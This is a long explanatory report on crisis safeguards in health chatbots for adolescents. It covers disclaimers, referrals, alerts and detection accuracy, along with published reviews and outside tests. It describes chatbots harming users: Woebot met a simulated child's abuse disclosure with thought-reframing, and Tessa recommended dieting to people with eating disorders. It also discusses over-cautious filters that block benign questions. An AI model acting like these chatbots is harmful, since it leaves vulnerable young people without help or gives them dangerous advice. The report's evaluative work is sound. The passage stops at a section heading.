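# Safety Features in Health Chatbots for Young People: Disclaimers, Helpline Referrals and What Happens Without Them

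## What the safety features are and how they work

A health chatbot is a program that answers questions about health in ordinary conversation. Its safety features are the notices, referrals and alerts that developers add to tell users what the chatbot cannot do and to help them reach someone who can help in an emergency. The two most familiar are a statement that the chatbot does not replace a clinician and a message with the number of a crisis line. Young people particularly need both because many of them tell a chatbot about problems they have told nobody else.

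### The chatbots and their young users

Young people use three kinds of chatbot for health questions. A purpose-built health chatbot gives health information or support and little else. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, helps with all kinds of tasks, including health questions. A companion chatbot, such as a character on Character.AI or Replika, acts as a friend, partner or fictional person, and its makers design it to hold the user's attention.

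*Toward Safe Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Conversational Agents* (Park, Singh and Wisniewski, 2024) describes purpose-built chatbots for adolescents on subjects from depression and anxiety to birth control. Most of the sexual health chatbots were scripted, meaning that they sent prewritten replies chosen by fixed rules or by a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). A scripted chatbot can only send sentences that someone has checked, but some users found the advice generic and no better than a web search. General assistants and many newer health chatbots run on a large language model, which composes each new reply from patterns in its training text. Developers cannot read those replies in advance, so they need other ways to catch bad ones.

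The best recent estimate of how many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice comes from a US survey in November 2025. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people nationally, had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21 and 25.0% among females. In February and March 2025, the same team had found a share of 13.1% using slightly different wording, as reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*.

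Of the users in the later survey, 42.8% asked for advice at least once a month, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told no one they were asking for it. McBain and colleagues did not ask which chatbot people used or whether anyone had disclosed a crisis, so the figures measure the audience for these safeguards but not how many people need one on a given day. That number is unlikely to be small, since the paper also cites a 2023 federal survey in which 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide.

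### Five safeguards and the harms they address

A medical disclaimer states that the chatbot is not a clinician and that its answers do not replace professional advice. It is meant to keep users from taking a fluent answer for a diagnosis, then acting on it or putting off seeing a doctor. The timing varies, but many research chatbots give the disclaimer once, when the user signs up, which may be weeks before they ask a question for which the disclaimer matters.

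A not-human notice tells users that they are talking to software. It is meant to keep them from becoming attached to the chatbot or believing that someone is listening who would step in if things got bad. According to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), Google has rules for users under 18 that aim to stop Gemini from claiming to be human. The notice serves a different purpose from the disclaimer, since a teenager can know that a chatbot is software and still believe what it says about a medicine.

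In a helpline referral, the chatbot gives the user the name of a crisis line or other service and a way to reach it. In the United States, the service is usually 988, the national suicide and crisis line. The referral is meant to ensure that a person in danger is not left alone with a program that cannot visit, call back or take responsibility.

An adult alert is a message the system sends to a parent, clinician or chosen contact about a user at risk. It is meant to help young people who will not or cannot ask for help themselves. For example, a student therapy chatbot in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse so that a human could follow up immediately.

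A warm handoff connects the chat directly to a human counselor, which could help users who would not call a helpline number themselves. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, want researchers to test it with young people, but they say it is still unresolved how a transfer would start, what would happen when no counselor is free, and who would be liable. All four authors work at Crisis Text Line, a service that would receive such handoffs.

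### A crisis response, step by step

Every crisis response starts with crisis detection, the step that determines whether a message or conversation signals serious risk. If detection fails, none of the later steps happen.

Designers disagree about how the chatbot should then reply. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 purpose-built chatbots that generate their own text. One switched off the language model when suicide came up and sent prewritten messages with crisis lines. Another, Clare R, gave a referral and also blocked further use of the app. Others continue the conversation. Stopping avoids the risk that the language model could generate something harmful during a crisis, but it may also end the only conversation the person was willing to have. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective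 study of how chatbot conversations affect suicide risk in young people, so designers are relying on clinical judgment for now.

The next step is to choose a service that fits the user's country and problem. A US number is useless in Japan, and a suicide line may be the wrong place for someone with an eating disorder. Some companies buy this matching from a supplier. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises more than 1,500 verified services in over 170 countries, sorted by 24 crisis topics. Anthropic, which makes Claude and requires its users to be 18 or older, uses ThroughLine's list for a banner that offers 988 in the United States and Canada, and the Samaritans in Britain.

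The fourth step is connecting the user to a crisis line. If a chatbot only gives a phone number, the user has to make contact without further help. In April 2026 Google announced a "one-touch" panel for Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line and stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. This is still a referral rather than a warm handoff, because the user has to press the button.

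The last feature is follow-up, in which someone checks whether the person is safe. This is expensive, and most of the chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had no human monitoring. But it is feasible on a small scale. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found none that met their criteria for contacting the user.

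### Keywords, classifiers and a model's own judgment

The simplest detector is a keyword trigger, which activates when a message contains a word on a list. It is inexpensive to run and predictable, but it ignores meaning, so it flags a school essay on suicide prevention and misses despair expressed in words that aren't on the list. One small test illustrates this weakness. In June 2025 the journalist Stephanie Hepburn gave several chatbots the same sentence hinting at suicidal thoughts. The general assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answered with crisis resources, but Character.AI's help button did not appear. Hepburn concluded in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that specific words triggered the button.

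A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labeled as risky or safe, and scores new ones. The banner in Claude depends on one, and Koko, an online peer-support platform, used another to find users at risk. A classifier's accuracy depends on its labels, and clinicians sometimes disagree with them. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), two clinicians checked 794 messages from an existing collection and changed the label on 55.

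The third method leaves the decision to the language model holding the conversation, which has context that can be decisive. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot that combines a classifier with the model's own judgment. Clinicians found 80 conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, but the chatbot had still given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code for self-harm and later wrote only in that code. The classifier missed those messages, but the model interpreted them correctly. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker. Clinicians also read only conversations that another language model had selected, so the true number of misses could be higher.

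A model's judgment can also be inconsistent. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to judge whether chatbot replies met a set of safety rules. Of 65 replies that contained a crisis resource, the model marked 55 as lacking one. When the researchers asked it directly whether a resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55.

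### Sensitivity, specificity and the price of caution

Two measures of how well a detector works are sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. For example, a hypothetical service might have 10,000 conversations a day, 100 of them with a user in serious danger, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

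| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The detector raises 585 alarms, of which only 90, about 15%, are correct. Its sensitivity and specificity both seem high, but people not at risk outnumber those at risk 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. If the designers make the detector more cautious, raising sensitivity to 95% but lowering specificity to 90%, it catches five more people at risk and raises 495 more false alarms.

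Real detectors show the same pattern. The classifier in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* had 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but only 67% of its flags were correct. It was built to detect mental health as a topic, which is far more common than a crisis. If a crisis detector had the same sensitivity and specificity, a smaller share of its flags would be correct.

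Lyu and colleagues built a system in which a language model extracts facts from a conversation and fixed rules, settled by two trainee clinical psychologists, determine the verdict. To be cautious, the system assumed the dangerous answer whenever a fact was uncertain, but its rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% when the same language model judged directly. After a later revision, the system blocked 16.0% of replies, up from 6.0%, on a set of health questions that look risky but that most automated filters had rated harmless.

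The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. An unneeded banner is a small annoyance, but an unneeded message to a parent can reveal something private and stop a teenager from ever confiding in the chatbot again. A detector may therefore be accurate enough for helpline referrals but far too inaccurate for alerting adults.

### Therabot: several layers at once

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows how safety features can work together when money and staff are available. Its developers trained it on therapy dialogues curated by clinicians and gave it a robot avatar so that nobody would mistake it for a person. When a separate classifier detects signs of a crisis, a flashing button offers a direct connection to 911, 988 or Crisis Text Line, and a member of the care team calls or texts the user. The chatbot continues the conversation even if the user ignores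 the button and refuses the call.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot, Therabot, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so inappropriate replies were rare, but they occurred even though Therabot had been in development since 2019.

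The trial cannot show what any single layer contributed, because everyone with access to Therabot had all of them. It also provides little evidence about teenagers in crisis, because the participants were adults and the researchers had screened out people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. The safety concerns arose even in this group. Clinicians also supervised all of the chatbot's replies, which Olisaeloka and colleagues think is unlikely to work at scale. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative system is ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

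### Why adolescents are a special case

Researchers have tested most chatbots with prompts that reflect the general population, but adolescents differ in ways that make almost every step above harder. For example, they tend to disclose indirectly. Zuromski and colleagues describe hints, ambiguous phrases and warning signs scattered over many messages, in slang that changes quickly. A detector that reads one message at a time will miss much of this. Long conversations are difficult even for good models. In Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in only 86% of longer conversations. The two sets of test cases differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of conversation length.

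Adults in crisis may fear hospital or stigma, but teenagers also worry that their parents will find out. The adult alert works only if the young person discloses something, and the prospect of an alert gives them a reason not to. Some young people are also in danger at home, and it is an open question whether a chatbot can recognize those cases.

Adolescents are also unusually sensitive to approval, and chatbots give it freely. Zuromski and colleagues suspect that warm, validating replies may lead a young person to believe they are already getting enough help, and so to put off talking to a parent or clinician. They say nobody has yet tested this in young people. The same warmth might also be useful. In Science News Explores' *What to know about using AI chatbots for therapy*, the psychologist Vaile Wright suggests that a teenager could ask a chatbot how to raise a problem with their father.

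### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

A company can truthfully announce a safeguard that doesn't help its users, because a safeguard only helps if several steps work in sequence. It is useful to ask about each step separately.

1. Is the feature built in? Published descriptions can usually settle this, and few research chatbots for young people pass.
2. Does it appear when someone needs it? Finding out takes an audit of real conversations, as with Ash, or a simulated-user test, in which researchers pose as a user and rate the replies.
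3. Does the user notice it? A disclaimer on the sign-up page may be in place and on time and still go unread.
4. Does the user act on it? For referrals the measure is uptake, the share of people given a referral who then use the service. Chatbot companies hold the data on clicks, and outside researchers cannot see them. One way to raise uptake is barrier reduction, which means asking why a person would not use a service and answering that reason with facts.
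5. Does the person fare better? Only a study that follows people over time can answer this, preferably one that assigns the safeguard at random.

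## Thirty-nine research chatbots for young people: how often safeguards are built in

Most of what researchers know about safeguards in young people's health chatbots comes from papers describing the chatbots. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* (Park, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of mental health chatbots and noted which safety features each paper mentioned. More than half of the papers mentioned no safety features.

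### Search, inclusion rules and coding

In February 2024 Park searched four databases (ProQuest, Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed) for papers that combined a term for chatbots, a term for young people and the word "mental". The search returned 224 records, 94 of them duplicates. Park dropped 54 of the remaining 130 after reading titles and abstracts and another 42 after reading the full text, then found five more in the references of the 34 that were left.

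To qualify, a paper had to be peer reviewed and report empirical results. The chatbot had to hold a two-way conversation with young people about mental health, with no human writing the replies. Park left out papers that covered only physical health, so a chatbot that only answers questions about contraception or acne would not be in the sample.

Park coded the papers, with one colleague advising and another checking the results. No second reader independently coded all the papers, so there is no figure for how often two readers would have agreed.

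The sample also contains slightly fewer than 39 chatbots, because Woebot, Aroha and MYLO, which offer psychological support, each appear in two studies, and one study tested questions for a chatbot that had not been built. The chatbot was a prototype in 26 studies, and few of the chatbots were products that a teenager could have found in an app store. Twenty-eight studies had fewer than 100 participants.

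### The counts

| Safety feature described | Studies | Share of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is not a human expert or a replacement for care | 12 | 31% |
| Emergency contact, such as a crisis line or a health professional | 10 | 26% |
| Alert to a trusted adult or an expert | 2 | 5% |
| No safety feature addressed | 21 | 54% |

One summary sentence in the review mistakenly gives 21 of 39 (54%) as the number of studies that discussed safety features, and calls this less than half. According to the detailed text, 18 studies (46%) discussed them and 21 did not.

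The first three rows add up to 24 features across 18 studies because a study can appear in more than one row. If those rows cover everything the 18 papers described, at least 12 described only one feature. Layered protection like Therabot's was therefore rare, even among studies that reported safety features.

The first row also combines the not-human notice and the medical disclaimer, so neither could exceed 31% in these papers, and the true figure for medical disclaimers alone may be much lower.

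The second row covers features that work differently. *A Chatbot to Support Young People During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ludin, Holt-Quick and colleagues, 2022) describes Aroha, a New Zealand chatbot for worries about the pandemic, which had a module called "Get expert help". A chatbot for teenagers with type 1 diabetes analyzed what users typed and could bring up crisis services in response. A help module suits someone who already knows they need help, while analyzing messages can reach someone who hasn't asked, but only if the crisis detection works.

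### Two alert systems

Only two of the 39 studies described a chatbot that could alert an adult. One of them, *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People* (Grové, 2021), described a chatbot for Australian secondary schools. If a user typed a trigger word such as "suicide", "dead" or "die", the system would notify a support contact whom the user and the researchers had agreed on during the consent process.

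Agreeing on the contact in advance means teenagers know who would find out, and it lets those who are unsafe at home choose someone other than a parent. The trigger is much cruder, since a simple word list could send an alert when a student writes that their phone is dead. Grové's paper covers the design stage, before a planned pilot in two schools, so it has no evidence on how often the list would send false alerts.

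*Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* (Nicol, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the other alert, which was part of a trial of a version of Woebot for teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned 18 patients aged 13 to 17 to use the app or join a waiting list. Everyone filled in a standard depression questionnaire six times over 12 weeks, including a question about suicidal thoughts. If an answer raised concern, the system emailed the study team, and the lead investigator called the patient's doctor. The doctor could assess the patient or ask the study's psychiatrist to do so by phone.

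Ten participants set off at least one alarm. Park reports this as 10 of 18 (56%), while Nicol and colleagues report 10 of 17 (59%) because they excluded one participant who turned out not to meet the entry criteria. Four of the ten were using the chatbot, and the other six were on the waiting list with no access to it. The alarm was part of the trial and worked independently of Woebot.

The 5% in the table includes the questionnaire, which Park counted as a chatbot safety feature although it was a precaution by the research team. Without it, only one of the 39 studies includes an adult alert, and that chatbot had not yet been piloted.

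Woebot had its own safeguards. It told users that it was a robot and not a crisis service, and it listed helplines. When it detected worrying language, it asked the user to confirm the concern and gave the number of a local suicide line if needed. Unfortunately, Nicol and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The questionnaire had identified four app users with possible suicidal thoughts, so a comparison could have shown whether the chatbot flagged the same people.

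The trial is more informative about the work that alerts create. In 12 weeks, 10 of the 17 teenagers set off 28 alarms. Four set off one each, four set off three and two set off six. The psychiatrist interviewed four of them by phone, spoke to their mothers and helped refer two to a child psychiatrist. The participants had recently been diagnosed, so the rate would be lower among ordinary users. Even at a tenth of that rate, a service with 100,000 young users would have to handle more than 16,000 alarms in 12 weeks.

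### Unreported safeguards and absent ones

Park could only code what the papers mentioned, and lists this among the review's limitations. An author writing about avatar design has little reason to describe a chatbot's crisis line, and a conference paper may not have room for it. The 54% is therefore the share of studies that reported no safety feature. The share of chatbots without one is probably lower, but the papers alone don't show by how much.

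A second review illustrates the difference between having safeguards and reporting them. In *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched up to March 2025 for chatbots tested with young people who were seeking or receiving treatment. Six of the ten studies they found described safety features. One of the six was the Nicol trial, which described Woebot's crisis detection. The other four included a different Woebot trial, with 141 patients aged 13 to 17. Woebot probably had safeguards in both trials, but only the Nicol paper described them.

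The missing information is still a problem, because a clinic that wants to offer one of these chatbots to depressed teenagers needs to know what happens when a user mentions suicide, and in most cases it could not find this out from the published study. Park also found that only four of the 39 studies described support to protect the research participants themselves. In one of them, participants knew that a professional would phone if they reported an emergency. None of the papers mentioned a plan for mandated reporting, the legal duty of some professionals to report suspected abuse.

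A paper's description of a feature doesn't show that the feature works. Park's counts don't distinguish a tested crisis detector from an untested word list. They also don't show whether users saw the reminder or called the helpline number.

None of the 39 studies used a generative model. The main danger with a scripted chatbot is that it misses a disclosure and continues with a lesson about sleep. Unlike a scripted chatbot, a generative one can invent a dose or agree with a delusion, so a missing safeguard matters more, but its developers also have more reason to add one. Park's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the systems that most young people use now.

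Newer counts only partly fill this gap. Olisaeloka and colleagues' review of generative chatbots is the closest counterpart. Hawke and colleagues found one study of a chatbot built on GPT-4, for young cancer patients in Japan. Its developers said it escalated automatically when it detected distress, but only five patients tried the chatbot.

### What happened when researchers typed the words

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Current State of Chatbots for Digital Health*, avoided the reporting problem by downloading the chatbots and talking to them. They searched app stores and the scientific literature up to March 2023 and found 36 free, working health chatbots. Two researchers independently assessed each one over several conversations on different days. They simulated users, and their messages included plain statements of suicidal intent as well as single words such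 as "suicide".

Only 16 of the 36 chatbots (44%) gave a coherent and appropriate reply. Of those, 14 pointed the user to a crisis line or emergency service. The other two, Laura and Replika, asked the user to confirm the suicidal thoughts, which Xue and colleagues also accepted as appropriate. If a helpline referral were required, only 14 of the 36 (39%) would pass. The messages were about as clear as they could be, so the chatbots would probably do worse with the hints and slang that teenagers often use.

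Some chatbots in the sample, including ChatGPT and Replika, were not built specifically for health, and the researchers tested only free features. The sample was not limited to products for young people, but 27 of the 36 chatbots had a store rating that allowed teenagers or users of all ages, so young people could easily have come across them.

Park's 26% for emergency contacts and Xue's 39% for helpline referrals come from different samples and measure different things, so they don't show that commercial chatbots are safer than academic ones. Xue's test does provide direct evidence that many health chatbots lacked a working crisis response, which Park's review could not establish.

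Xue and colleagues also looked for links between features and app store ratings. iPhone apps that could respond to suicidal thoughts had lower ratings, while the result for Android was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak because there were few apps and many variables, but it gives no reason to think that users rate apps higher for having this safeguard.

### Nutrition, smoking and sexual health

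Outside mental health, researchers have paid even less attention to safety. Han, Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Chatbots for Nutrition and Physical Activity Health Promotion*, found only five relevant studies with adolescents. In one, the researchers monitored conversation logs to judge whether the chatbot was practical to use, not to look for users at risk.

Chatbots about food and exercise need crisis detection too. One of the five, from Belgium, also took questions about mental health. When Han and colleagues presented their findings to a panel of 16 Australians aged 13 to 18, the panel warned that careless messages about food can contribute to eating disorders. Its members also wanted chatbots to supplement advice from a qualified professional and never replace it, which is roughly the message of a medical disclaimer.

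Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, reviewed 15 studies of chatbots for goals such as quitting smoking, exercising more and taking medication. Only one study reported on safety. It had 31 participants, with an average age of 56, and found no adverse events.

Finding no adverse events among 31 people does not rule out a substantial risk. If each person had a probability *p* of an adverse event, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)³¹, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9%. A chatbot that harmed one user in eleven could therefore still have shown no adverse events in this study.

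Neither Park nor Aggarwal and colleagues give a separate count for sexual health chatbots, but both include Bzz, a Dutch chatbot that answered teenagers' questions about sex, drugs and alcohol. Two national health promotion institutes developed its content. The 920 adolescents in the study, whose average age was 15, considered it faster and more anonymous than information lines and search engines. If some teenagers choose a chatbot because they would rather not contact a phone service, a helpline referral points them to the option they were avoiding.

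### Why trials of whole chatbots cannot isolate a safeguard

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants, mainly aged 15 to 39. Three of the trials used generative chatbots. Chatbots in 18 of the 31 trials (58%) had some safety measure, such as a crisis line, access to a professional or monitoring for suicidal thoughts.

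On average, chatbots reduced mental distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with the control groups, a small to moderate effect. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the trials as having a high risk of bias. They extracted data on safety measures but did not include adverse events among their outcomes. A few people could have got much worse even though the average improved, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether the chatbots were safe. Dropout makes safety harder to judge, since 17 of the trials lost more than a fifth of their chatbot group, and people may have stopped replying because they were bored or because they were in trouble.

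The researchers tested whether the effect depended on seven characteristics of the trials and chatbots, but safety measures were not among them. One characteristic was whether the chatbot sent "reminders". Unlike in Park's review, the word here refers to greetings and prompts to log in, not medical disclaimers.

Comparing trials of chatbots with and without safeguards would not have shown much about whether the safeguards help. Feng and colleagues found larger effects on distress in trials whose participants already had symptoms or a diagnosis, and researchers who recruit such participants have the most reason to include a crisis line. Chatbots with safeguards could therefore appear to work better simply because their users had more room to improve.

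The effect of the safeguards can't be isolated within a single trial either. Feng and colleagues included only trials in which the control group had a waiting list, reading material or usual care instead of a chatbot. As in the Therabot trial, the chatbot group received the exercises, friendly tone, daily prompts and safeguards together.

To isolate the effect of a safeguard, researchers would need to randomly assign users to two versions of the same chatbot that differ only in that feature. This is straightforward for a medical disclaimer but harder for a helpline referral, because few ethics boards would let researchers withhold a crisis number from someone who is suicidal. Researchers usually avoid this problem by giving everyone the standard referral and giving half of them something extra.

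Such a trial also has to be large, because most users never trigger the feature. Suppose 2% of users receive a referral and 10% of those contact the service. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 referred users in each group. That requires 10,000 users per group, or 20,000 in total, which is about two-thirds as many people as in all 31 trials combined. A university team with a prototype and 100 volunteers cannot run that experiment, but a company or platform with many users could.

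## Health apps tested from outside: Woebot and Wysa, Tessa, and a 2026 review

Anyone can test a health chatbot's safeguards by downloading the app, posing as a user and reading the replies. Outsiders did this with purpose-built health chatbots in 2018, 2023 and 2026, and each time they found serious failures in products that clinicians had helped to design or had recommended. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails, but measuring how much one helps may take a trial with 20,000 users.

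### The BBC's test of Woebot and Wysa

In December 2018 the BBC journalist Geoff White tested Woebot and Wysa, two apps based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and correct distorted thoughts. HerFamily, an Irish parenting site, reported that both apps were supposed to flag dangerous situations. The North East London NHS Foundation Trust, a public health provider, was recommending Wysa for children's mental health after trying it with staff and young people.

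White posed as a 12-year-old and told Woebot that someone was forcing them to have sex. Woebot replied that it was sorry, but that this "shows me how much you care about connection". When White added that the child was scared, the app suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced. White then changed the message to a worry about being pressured into sex, and the reply was about adjusting anxiety to a healthy level. According to the case study in *2.3.1 Safety*, part of an online report on technology in mental health, neither Woebot nor Wysa told the apparent victim to seek emergency help. Both also missed signs of drug use and eating disorders.

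Anne Longfield, then the Children's Commissioner for England, said the apps were not currently "fit for purpose" for children. She wanted them to recognize a clear breach of the law or of child safeguarding and flag it for a human to act on.

In response, Woebot's maker updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Touchkin, which made Wysa, promised an update but continued to promote the app to teenagers. It argued that Wysa would not increase the risk of self-harm even when it misclassified a message. That doesn't address the BBC's finding, because a child who reports abuse and gets a breathing exercise may still be in the same danger even if the reply doesn't make self-harm more likely. The NHS trust said it would test Wysa further.

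A handful of messages from one journalist can't show how often the apps failed, but they were an easy test because they stated the child's age and the abuse outright.

### How a scripted chatbot misses a disclosure

Woebot's maker, Woebot Health, said on its safety page that writers and clinicians wrote the conversations, while software interpreted each user's message and picked a suitable technique. In a later summary, Woebot Health (2024) listed relationships, sleep, money worries, and symptoms of anxiety or depression among the problems the software could recognize.

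A chatbot like this compares each message with a list of categories, picks the closest match and sends the reply that someone wrote for that category. If the list doesn't include child abuse, the software may still match a message about it to another category. A message that mentions sex and another person looks most like a relationship problem, and a warm line about connection would suit someone nervous about a new partner. This would explain Woebot's reply, although the description of the software dates from more than five years after the BBC's test, and the 2018 version may have worked differently.

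A well-designed system would also have a reply for messages it doesn't recognize, but this can fail too. Woebot's software could detect when a user was not following the prompts, so that it could steer the conversation back to them. That works well when someone has wandered off topic, but it is the wrong response to a child who reports abuse in the middle of a mood exercise.

The therapy itself made things worse, because CBT exercises are designed for distorted thoughts, such as "everyone hates me". Suggesting a more balanced thought assumes that the user is exaggerating. The child in White's test had good reason to be scared, and an exercise meant to correct that fear implies that the problem is in the child's thinking.

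Developers can fix a failure like this by adding a category for abuse, but they have to anticipate each kind of disclosure and the many ways people word it. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025), eight mental health workers tried Wysa and the companion chatbot Replika in the summer of 2023. One of them, a crisis line volunteer, played someone disclosing rape as a minor. Wysa blurred out the age in the message, apparently because it detected that the number was sensitive, but this did not help the user. The workers also had to be very direct before either chatbot recognized a crisis. One worker praised Wysa for declining to give a diagnosis and advising the user to seek one elsewhere.

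In *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* (2021), Vilaza and McCashin warn that a bad experience with a chatbot can also make people less willing to see a clinician later. If a child has told nobody else about a problem, the chatbot's first reply may affect whether they ask for help again.

### Tessa and the script that changed

Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, began in 2018 with grant funding and support from behavioral health researchers. It used a script, which seemed safe because a script can only send approved sentences and a careless remark about food can harm these users. The company Cass, then called X2AI, helped design Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it as a way to take a program called Body Positive.

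The researchers had tested a scripted version of Tessa. One of them told NPR (2023) that AI "isn't ready for this population", so the team had written every response in advance. The research supported this scripted version but did not show that Tessa could answer open questions or replace a helpline.

In 2023 NEDA closed its human helpline and directed people to other resources, including the chatbot Tessa. Tessa was offline within a week of the announcement. Morris (2023) reported the withdrawal on May 31 in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*.

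The complaint that led to Tessa's withdrawal came from Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who posted on Instagram that the chatbot had given harmful advice, including advice on restrictive dieting. According to Gizmodo, the psychologist Alexis Conason then tried Tessa and got the same language about "healthy and sustainable" weight loss. Patient Safety Learning's *USA: Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* describes screenshots posted by other users, in which Tessa continued to recommend dieting after they had told it that they had an eating disorder. Conason wrote that such advice, which is ordinary on many health websites, would "further promote the eating disorder".

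NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's claims. It later deleted that statement, acknowledged that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful" and took the program down for an investigation. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot, and outsiders could not tell how many had received the same advice.

NEDA and Cass disagreed about the cause. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. She told TheWrap that the arrangement did not allow for generative programming, and blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot.

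Rauws's explanation of the technical cause is more convincing. Thompson also said that the experts behind Tessa would never have scripted such advice, and if they didn't, something other than the script must have produced it. The reference to bad actors is harder to accept because two professionals separately received similar answers. Even if someone had tried to trick Tessa, a chatbot limited to prewritten replies could not have composed new diet advice. The two public accounts don't establish who knew about the upgrade.

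Either way, the script was the safeguard, and the upgrade removed it while the chatbot kept its name and the reputation it had from the earlier research. Sending the chatbot a fixed set of test messages after each upgrade would have taken little effort and might have caught the problem before users did.

### What a referral is worth when the service has closed

Before 2023, NEDA's helpline was an obvious service for any chatbot, not only Tessa, to name when a user in the United States mentioned an eating disorder. Any chatbot that kept naming it after that was sending people to a service that no longer existed. Three years later, Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) still warned developers that the number was permanently disconnected and told them to use the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead.

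A referral to a closed service does not connect anyone to help, but most tests would not detect the problem. Neither Park's count of emergency contacts nor Xue and colleagues' test required anyone to call the number, so a researcher could record a disconnected number as a working safeguard.

Giving a number that no longer works may even be worse than giving none. Calling takes effort and courage, and a person who finally does it and reaches nobody may decide that there is no help. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the possibility is a good reason to check and update helpline lists regularly. In a scripted chatbot, someone has to edit the sentence that contains the number. A language model may also have learned an old number from its training text, so its developers need to supply a current list and check that the model uses it.

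Replacing a closed helpline with a chatbot also leaves the chatbot with no specialized service to refer people to when it can't help them. A general crisis line such as 988 can still take calls from people who are suicidal, but those who are frightened about their eating and in no immediate danger have lost the service that suited them best.

### Common Sense Media's 2026 review

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, ran the most thorough of the three tests. It worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and tested five apps between January 15 and April 29, 2026.

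| App | How young people get it | Who replies | Overall risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Through schools and health providers | A human coach, with suggestions from AI | Minimal |
| Alongside | Through schools | A chatbot that alerts school staff | Low |
| Wysa (consumer app) | App stores | A chatbot | Unacceptable |
| Earkick | App store, until April 2026 | A chatbot | None published |
| Youper | App stores, until April 2026 | A chatbot | None published |

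Five researchers and evaluators had more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps, using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. They covered 13 conditions and concerns, from anxiety and ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Some testers disclosed a problem in a single message, and others revealed it gradually or took it back. The psychiatrists read every transcript and judged whether the replies met clinical standards.

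The ratings are expert judgments, and the review gives examples and patterns instead of a failure rate for each app. It did not examine whether teenagers would follow the advice or whether the services named were any good. The Common Sense Media institute that does this work takes some money from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says they have no influence over its tests or scores.

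Sonar is unusual in the group because its young users never talk to a chatbot. Its low risk rating supports using trained people assisted by software, but does not show that a chatbot is safe on its own.

### How the apps handled a crisis

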